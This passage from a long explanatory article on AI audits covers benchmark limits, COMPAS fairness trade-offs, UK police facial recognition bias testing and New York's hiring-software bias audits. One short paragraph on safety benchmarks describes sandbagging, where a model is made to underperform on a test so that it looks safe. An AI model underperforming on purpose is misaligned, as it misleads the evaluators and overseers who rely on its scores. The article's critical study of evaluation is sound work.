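# Fairness and safety audits as the capstone assessment of an AI system: designs that go beyond benchmark scores

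## What an AI audit examines and what a benchmark score leaves out

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The criteria can come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or a company's own promises. The practice has two older models. In a financial audit, an accountant checks a company's books on behalf of people who cannot see them. In a discrimination study, researchers send out pairs of testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, and record how a landlord treats each of them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces the outside auditing of algorithms back to these paired tests.

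Developers more often describe their systems with benchmark scores than with audit results. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Each benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions and a count of the right answers. Benchmarks cost little to run, and anyone can repeat one. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the one for classifying general-purpose models as a systemic risk.

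*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. It uses "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit normally needs both. Running a benchmark is one kind of evaluation, so it covers only part of an audit.

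An audit is supposed to produce assurance, meaning justified confidence among people outside the project that a claim about the system is true. The degree of assurance depends on how much the auditors examined, what access they had and which methods they used. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines an audit more strictly than most definitions do, requiring formal access to the system and an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. This excludes the typical impact assessment, a forecast of possible harms that a company usually writes about itself.

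A capstone assessment is the final examination of an AI system, bringing all the evidence together before someone decides whether to deploy it, keep using it or withdraw it. In teaching, a capstone project is the last piece of work in a course, and some auditor training uses the word in that sense. BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) requires candidates for full certification to complete a capstone project that combines risk assessment, bias testing and audit practice. A small commercial course from Compassionate AI ends with an audit of a real company's AI tool.

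### Three strands of evidence

A subgroup test checks whether the system works equally well for different people by reporting results separately for each group and for combinations such as Black women. It cannot explain a gap it finds or detect one in a group that barely appears in the test data. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, tests whether a determined adversary can succeed. It cannot prove that no other weaknesses exist or show how often ordinary users would run into the ones it found. A documentation review uses other evidence to check whether what the developer (who builds the model or product) or the deployer (who puts it to use on people) has written about the system is true. It misses anything that nobody wrote down.

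Each strand of an audit depends on the others. Suppose a developer reports that it tested a chatbot on medical questions and found few errors. An auditor has to run new tests to learn whether the version now on sale does as well, but also needs the report to know which version the developer tested and on which questions. In practice, such records are often poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an industry in which developers working on several projects at once regard them as optional and slow to produce.

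### Who carries out an audit, and what they can see

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. They can in principle read everything, including source code, training data and the results of abandoned tests. Outsiders trust them less, partly because companies rarely publish what their internal auditors find, as Verma and colleagues note. In a commissioned audit, an outside firm works under contract to the developer or a customer and sees only what the contract allows. In an uninvited audit, journalists, academics or campaigners study the system from outside, without a contract, using whatever they can collect.

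Much of the literature instead classifies these arrangements as first-, second- and third-party audits, which causes confusion. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a convention in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body hired to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. A consultancy paid by the developer could count as a third party under the first definition but not the second, so a press release announcing a "third-party audit" doesn't establish who paid for it.

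People also disagree about whether uninvited scrutiny counts as an audit. *Outsider Oversight* notes that by convention it does not, but credits journalists, academics and non-profit groups with a critical role in exposing weaknesses in AI systems. There seems little reason not to call their work an audit if it is structured, has stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion, though they usually lack access.

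Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can put questions to the system and see the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers a model has learned in training), and so mount stronger attacks or retrain the model to see what it can do. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of the company's own tests. Grey-box access, as *Access Denied* (2025) explains, lets auditors see some of the inner workings. Internal auditors may have all of these kinds of access, and commissioned auditors have negotiated for some of them. Uninvited auditors typically have black-box access or less.

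*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. An auditor can also repeat the same query as often as necessary, and the method works regardless of the system's internal workings. This is broadly consistent with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A vendor's contract may prohibit even black-box testing. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) recount how an AI start-up offered a prominent law school a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

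Brundage and colleagues observe that companies know their own systems but have an interest in the result, while independent assessors lack that interest but often see too little to judge the risk. They propose independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. At present, they write, developers that grant access to outsiders can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it, so an audit report ought to state the conditions under which its findings hold.

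### Error rates, and a dispute over criminal risk scores

Subgroup tests rest on a handful of rates, all of which come from a table with two rows and two columns. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. This was an uninvited audit in which the auditors could not even query the software: they obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk, and gives these counts:

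| Group and outcome over two years | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants who reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants who did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants who reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here reoffending. It was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags. It was 59% for Black defendants (2,174 of 3,696) and 35% for white defendants. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and it is the central measure in New York's rules for hiring software.

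Selection rates do not separate correct flags from wrong ones. The false positive rate measures the wrong ones, as the share of people without the condition whom the system flags. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the system misses. It was higher for white reoffenders, at 48%, than for Black reoffenders, at 28%. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

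ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the program treated Black defendants worse. Northpointe, the company that sold it, defended it as unbiased because its predictions were right about equally often for both groups. In its reply, ProPublica described this position as the view of the customers, mainly judges, rather than of the defendants. Both sides had calculated correctly on this point, but they used different cells of the same table.

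ProPublica did make a different mistake when its reporters put together the two-year data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this error raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. Each of those two rates is calculated within a single row of the table, so the balance between rows matters little, while precision mixes people from both rows.

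### Why fairness measures conflict

The dispute prompted a piece of mathematics that every auditor of a scoring system has to reckon with. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the rates obey a fixed relation. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. The system correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of the people who have the condition. By the definition of precision (PPV), it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags per person with the condition, and multiplying that by p/(1 − p) gives the number per person without it.

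Suppose a system has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have the condition. The system catches 350 of them. At a precision of 0.6, those 350 correct flags come with about 233 wrong ones among the 500 people without the condition, a false positive rate of about 47%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2. The system catches 140 of the 200 people with the condition and wrongly flags about 93 of the other 800, a false positive rate of about 12%. A person without the condition is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same share of real cases.

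Adjusting the system to close one gap between the groups opens another. Suppose its designers lowered the false positive rate in the first group to 12%, matching the other group, and kept the false negative rate at 30%. A flag would then be right about 86% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the other. Anyone acting on the flags would have good reason to take them more seriously for the first group, which is the unequal treatment the designers wanted to avoid. As long as the base rates differ, an imperfect system can match at most two of the three measures across groups.

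Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores before any threshold is applied. Their first requirement is that scores be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people who receive a 30% score turn out to have the condition. The other two are that people without the condition receive the same average score in both groups, and that people with it do too. A system can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those situations nearly holds. The result applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human judges.

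The theorem establishes that some gap must exist, but it does not settle how large the gap has to be, whether the data behind the base rates are sound or which gap does the most damage, so not every disparity is excusable. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and links the choice of measure to what happens after a person is flagged. If a flag leads to a penalty, the false positive rate matters directly. For example, if being flagged meant 100 extra days in custody, the COMPAS figures would imply that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants spent on average 21 more days in custody than white defendants. If a flag leads to help, such as a place in a support programme, the people wrongly passed over are the ones harmed, and the false negative rate deserves more attention. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results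 can defend or condemn almost any system, so the criteria have to name the measure beforehand.

Auditors also have to specify which groups they are comparing. Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants charged only with misdemeanours, the least serious offences, across different lengths of criminal record. Equal rates for two large groups would not guarantee equal rates within subgroups like these, so someone has to decide how finely to divide the groups.

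### Construct validity

The COMPAS table has another problem that choosing a different rate doesn't fix. ProPublica could count people as having "reoffended" only if a new offence led to a jail booking, so the table counts anyone who committed a crime and escaped arrest as not having reoffended. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, part of the difference in base rates may reflect policing rather than conduct.

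Researchers call this kind of problem one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly, so psychologists infer it from questionnaires. Reasoning, safety and fairness in an AI system are constructs in the same sense.

Psychologists have several ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates two of them with mathematics benchmarks. The first is convergent validity: if these benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. The second is discriminant validity: mathematics scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores for something else. If reading comprehension scores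 predicted a model's mathematics results just as well as other mathematics scores did, the label "mathematical reasoning" would overstate what the benchmarks measure. Psychologists also check whether the test items cover every important part of the construct, and whether the test resembles the setting in which people will use the system.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how benchmark designers handle these questions. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of the relevant ones recent and none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 articles that each introduced a benchmark for language models, and recorded how the designers defined what they were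 measuring, chose the tasks, scored the answers and argued for the result.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness", a common target of safety benchmarks, is an example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27.0%, the designers used convenience sampling, taking items from datasets that happened to be available. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for the rest a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its subject.

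These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. For most articles, the coding began with one reviewer's judgement, and when a second reviewer independently coded a random sample of 46, the two agreed only moderately (a score of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Reviewers can disagree about whether a definition is "contested", but the figure for statistical tests should be more reliable because a paper either reports one or does not. The survey covers conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of them influential.

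One of its worked examples, GSM8K, shows how a score can be valid for one claim and not for another. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, in which an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected number. Solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the total score does not separate these skills. When other researchers tested models on new, similar questions, performance dropped significantly, probably because the original questions or close variants were in the training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of skill at grade-school math, but they object to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning as a whole.

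A benchmark's choice of questions can subtly mislead. The questions in AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants take without a calculator, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from them would be a poor test of how well a model handles large numbers.

Safety benchmarks carry two extra risks, which Eriksson and colleagues discuss in their review of about 110 critical studies. Scores on some safety benchmarks rise closely with a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer can also program a model to underperform on a test, which critics call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most when a low score suggests the model is safe, as in a test of whether it could help with an attack.

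Ho and colleagues approach the subject from law and are more interested in what happens after an organisation buys a system. They list five limits of benchmarks. Fixed questions with fixed answers don't capture how people interact with a system, hostile input, or changes over time. The tasks are often proxies, such as a bar exam for legal reasoning. Test items leak into training data. Models improve until they all score near the maximum, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. The metrics have traditionally measured technical performance and not whether the system benefits anyone. Ho and colleagues welcome newer benchmarks that include bias and resistance to attack, but think the other limits remain.

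Designers can deal with leakage and saturation, at least for a time, by writing new questions. Better questions do much less for the remaining problems, which come from differences between a test and a workplace. A score for the software alone cannot show whether a caseworker will follow a wrong recommendation or overrule a right one. That takes a field test with ordinary users or live cases under real conditions. American federal policy has moved some way in this direction. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in conditions that reflect the real world, and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

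## British police face search: a subgroup test and what was done with it

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with photographs of people they have arrested. Forces across the UK upload those photographs to the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million images, according to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Software from the German company Cognitec does the matching. The Home Office commissioned a subgroup test of this software, and inspectors later examined how officers use the search results, so readers can compare the laboratory figures with evidence from real use.

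A search starts with a probe image, a still picture of the unknown person. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbell cameras and social media as sources. The software compares the face with every picture in the reference database, gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a candidate list with the closest faces at the top. Police can adjust the maximum length of the list and the threshold, which is the score a face must exceed to appear on the list. Without a threshold, the software fills the list even when the person is not in the database. A trained operator looks through the candidates, and an investigator then decides whether to pursue any of them.

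Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it happens after the event. Live facial recognition, a separate system, uses cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. British forces ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science.

A false match may make someone in the database a suspect because they look similar to the person in the probe image. The person in the probe image remains unknown and is not directly affected.

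### The laboratory test

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, is the full account of the test. NPL used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, a set that dates from an earlier test for London's Metropolitan Police in 2022. Each person had about ten photographs, some in the style of a police mugshot and others from phones and ordinary cameras, including selfies. To make a large reference database, NPL added about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

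In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the person in the probe image. In 3,914 other searches, NPL left that photograph out, so any candidate above the threshold was an error.

With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches that had a right answer. That is 99.9%, and a vendor could truthfully print it in a brochure. But without a threshold, every one of the other 3,914 searches would have produced a list of innocent people. The threshold is what keeps them off, at the price of some true matches:

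| Threshold | True matches found | Searches with no true match that returned someone anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The right-hand column is the false positive rate, counted here per search. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches and the person is in the database in 300 of them. At a threshold of 0.9, the software finds 276 of the 300 and makes no false matches. At 0.8, it finds 297, and 19 of the other 700 searches return the wrong people. At 0.7, it finds 299, and 228 searches return the wrong people. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 21 correct identifications and 19 false leads, while lowering it again to 0.7 adds only two more correct identifications and 209 more false leads.

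These rates apply to a database of 180,000 pictures. The real database is about a hundred times larger, so each probe image has far more chances of resembling a stranger. At the same threshold, false matches should be much more common in real searches than in the test.

### Results by group

The averages conceal large differences. NPL looked for gaps in false positives at 0.8, where there were enough errors to compare, and for gaps in missed matches at 0.9. The figures for 0.85 lie between the two:

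| Group in the probe image | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | True matches found at 0.85 | True matches found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
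| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, almost all the false matches for Black people came from searches for Black women. An auditor who reported results by ethnicity and by sex, but not by both together, would have published rates of 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women and missed the highest rate, 9.9% for Black women. That figure means that about one in ten searches using a picture of a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else, not that one Black woman in ten becomes a suspect. The person returned was usually from the same group as the person in the picture.

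The 9.9% figure is uncertain because it rests on 60 Black women. With about ten photographs of each, the test ran nearly 600 searches, but searches for the same woman are not independent. If her face resembles someone in the database, several of her pictures will probably produce a false match, and if it doesn't, perhaps none will. NPL gives a standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to stray by chance, of 2.6 percentage points. It would have been about 1.2 if the searches had been independent. The 600 searches therefore carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 5% to 15%.

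The figure for White people is even less certain. Its standard error is also 0.04 points, equal to the rate, which is what happens when one person accounts for every false match. The ratio of 5.5 to 0.04, about 140, is therefore too uncertain to treat as a fixed property of the software. But the difference between the rates is far too large to be chance, and it would remain even if the White rate were ten times higher.

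Researchers had known about gaps like these for years. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those programs classified faces rather than matching them, but the study made it normal to report results for combinations of groups.

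The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main ongoing tests of face-matching software and breaks down false positives by sex, age and region of birth. In 2019 it reported that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. These gaps have persisted even as overall accuracy has greatly improved. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a March 2025 result in which the best-performing system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That ratio compares two narrow groups at opposite extremes, and it doesn't show how often the software wrongly matches either of them.

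In the British test, NPL found that people aged 42 and over had the lowest false positive rate of any age group, at 0.1%, against 5.2% for people in their twenties. This is probably because only about a quarter of the photographs in the database showed people over 40, so an older face had fewer faces of a similar age to be confused with. A subgroup result can therefore change when either the software or the reference database changes.

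### The threshold as a fairness decision

The threshold police choose affects which groups bear most of the errors. At 0.8, false matches mainly affect Black women and Asian people in the database. At 0.9, the false matches disappear, but the software misses 17% of the Black men it should find, compared with 1% of the Asian men. A miss can harm the victim of the crime, or another suspect whom the right match would have cleared. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like the best compromise. It finds 97.4% of true matches, misses White and Black people about equally often and returns few false matches, although these still mostly affect Black women.

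NPL would call a system equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no real difference to people in operational use. Only a perfect system, or one with its threshold in the right place, is likely to show no variation. The significance criterion makes a system easier to pass in a small test, because a small test detects fewer differences than a large one. At a threshold of 0.85, searches for Black women produced false matches 1.2% of the time and searches for White people produced none. NPL considered this variation too small to assess as significant with 401 people, but the same gap might well have counted against the software in a test of 4,000.

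Whether a difference between groups matters in practice depends on factors such as the threshold in use and whom the police search for. NPL estimated the effect of whom the police search for by varying the mix of probe images. With equal numbers of images from six groups and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly placed at the top of a list, and White men 4%. When NPL reweighted the images to match arrests in England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. NPL concludes that the mix of people whom police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

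Black women account for about 1% of the arrests that NPL used but 9% of the false matches, about nine times their share. Asian men account for 7% of arrests and 27% of the false matches, while White men account for 69% of arrests and 29% of the false matches. The mix of searches determines how many people from each group appear on the lists, but these figures suggest that the software still shifts errors away from White men.

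NPL's reweighting still assumes a balanced database, and the real one is surely not balanced. If its 19 million images followed the same arrest figures, about 190,000 would show Black women and 13 million would show White men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A larger database contains more lookalikes, and the increase would raise the false positive rate most for White men. The ratio between groups could therefore be smaller in practice than in the test, though everyone's risk of a false match would be higher. Nobody has published a test on the real database that would settle this.

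### Raising the threshold, then lowering it

Police chiefs and ministers learned of the bias more than a year before NPL's report was published in December 2025. According to a government answer to a parliamentary question, on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, ministers first heard in October 2024, and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October for publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, met the Home Office and police bodies regularly throughout this period. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* of 5 December 2025, the ICO said it had heard of the bias only a week earlier and called this disappointing.

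In the meantime, police chiefs had responded to the finding by raising the threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that yielded a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs lowered the threshold again. Journalists at Liberty Investigates reported this in December 2025 in "UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology", which the campaign group Big Brother Watch cites in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026).

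Whether the fall from 56% to 14% harmed detective work depends on which leads were lost. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed only 8 of every 100 true matches, along with all the false ones. If the system performed the same way on police images as on the test photographs, most of the lost leads would have been worthless, and the higher threshold would have saved officers time as well as protecting innocent people.

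But police images are often much worse than the photographs in the test, which had about 200 pixels between the eyes and showed the whole face in focus. The photographers retook any phone picture with motion blur or closed eyes. Faces from a doorbell camera or dashcam may be small, dark or turned away. Poor images tend to score lower even against the right person, so a strict threshold may discard many true matches along with the false ones. NPL notes that image quality can shift the scores and that police may have to adjust the threshold to the kind of case. The reference photographs have faults too. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports a warning about police custody photographs from Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

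The chiefs may have had a reasonable case for returning to the low threshold, or they may have restored thousands of useless and unequally distributed leads. They could have found out by sampling the searches that returned someone only at the low threshold and checking how many of those leads were right, but the public record contains no such check.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. This is not an error rate, because the total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and a search can fail because the person isn't in the database. The figure does suggest that a list of possible matches seldom leads to an identification.

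### The human check

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it points to reissued guidance and to the trained staff who review every possible match by eye, and says policing is confident that its training and procedures protect the public from the bias. This defence has some force, because the test measured only what the software returns, and NPL explicitly excluded any correction by the people who read the lists. A competent operator will reject many false matches at a glance.

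A human check reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't necessarily spread them more fairly. Suppose staff reject nine out of ten false matches, whatever the person's group. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for White women. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black women would still be about 100 times the rate for White women. To reduce that disparity, staff would have to be better at spotting false matches of Black women than of White women. The task is also harder than comparing two random faces, because the software selects candidates who resemble the suspect.

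His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined how the check works and published its report on 11 November 2026. In 2025 it had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. After the bias became public, the government asked the inspectorate to look into whether anyone had been affected. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings from the *Guardian*'s coverage.

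The inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures with several faces, and blurred pictures of a kind that NPL had excluded from its test. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who had a right to be removed from the database were still in it.

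These findings refute the claim that trained staff reliably prevent a false match from leading to an arrest, because an investigator who thinks a match is evidence is not checking it. They do not show that the human check usually fails, since the inspectors wrote of "some investigators" and a small number of cases. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of what the technology can do. Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor who used to advise the police on the subject, told the *Guardian* that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny.

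The number of people harmed remains unknown. A UK parliamentary committee has asked the Home Office how many arrests have followed a wrong identification and how it tracks them. The committee's letter cites a February 2026 newspaper report about an Asian man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. A count would require good records, but according to CaraComp, inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, so a person can become a suspect with no record of why.

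According to inspectorate figures reported by CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the chiefs raised the threshold. If both figures use the same definition, a larger share of searches now returns a possible match than when police learned of the bias.

### The data protection audits

The ICO examined the same forces' documentation and governance. In March 2026 it wrote about its audits of Essex and Leicestershire police in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) and told forces to test their systems routinely for bias. By August its audits had covered five forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was lower for retrospective searches than for live cameras.

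Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the regulator's overall picture as mixed. The ICO supports responsible use of the technology, and wants forces to put a senior person clearly in charge and to check accuracy and bias. An individual force can act on part of that advice by training its staff, logging its searches and refusing bad images. But it would struggle to measure the bias of a national system alone, since even the laboratory's sample of 401 people left wide margins of error.

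### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office's technical remedy is new software from Idemia, a French company, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of this software on the same photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every true match in every group and made no false matches. NPL considers it equitable within that range.

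Differences between groups reappear outside the range. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the software found 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. At a looser threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches with no true match returned someone, and the only significant differences were between age groups. This is an improvement on Cognitec's software, which had a large ethnic gap at a lower overall error rate.

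On 4 November 2026, ministers described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The laboratory evidence supports a narrower claim, that the algorithm made no errors on clear photographs of 401 people at a well-chosen threshold. The test included only 60 Black women, so even with no false matches among them, the true rate could be a few per cent. The photographs have also become too easy to show where the software will fail, which is most likely on blurred CCTV images. The police don't yet have the new software. The Home Office says forces can start to adopt it from 2027, more than two years after ministers first heard about the bias in the old software.

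The same announcement set out plans for a new law that would require police technologies to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The inspectors found that the present law "hasn't kept up" with the technology and leaves forces unsure of the legal basis for their searches.

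A duty to test would not have prevented what happened with Cognitec's software, because the Home Office did commission an independent test, and it found the problem. The police then set the threshold out of public view, and the regulator did not know there was anything to ask about. The watchdog could change that if it had the right to see results as soon as they exist and to question the threshold that police forces choose. The announcement of 4 November mentions neither of these powers, nor any test on the kinds of image that officers submit.

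## New York's bias audits of hiring software

New York City has required bias tests for hiring software since 2023, under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), and British ministers plan to require them for police technology. An employer in New York that uses hiring software must have an outside auditor compare how often it selects people of different sexes and races, and must publish the figures. Researchers have since collected more than a hundred of these audits, which show what a compulsory subgroup test produces.

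### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, label, ranking or recommendation for a person, if an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. This includes early screening, even when a person makes the final choice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the quoted phrase to cases where the software's output is the only factor in the decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported.

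The law doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview, and employers judge for themselves whether they are covered. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law also doesn't cover an employer that uses software to search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because only people who have applied for a specific job count as candidates.

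A covered employer needs a bias audit less than a year old. It must post a summary on its website, with the date, the source of the data and the figures for each group. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications the software will assess. A candidate may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for meeting these requirements, although a vendor can commission an audit that several customers rely on. The auditor must have no stake in the software or in the companies that sell or use it.

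Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and an employer may keep using software that does badly in its audit. Other laws cover discrimination, and in the city a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles it. Fines under Local Law 144 are for failing to audit the software, publish the results or give the required notices. They are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000, plus penalties for missing notices.

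### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For software that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

If the software only produces scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median. The group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

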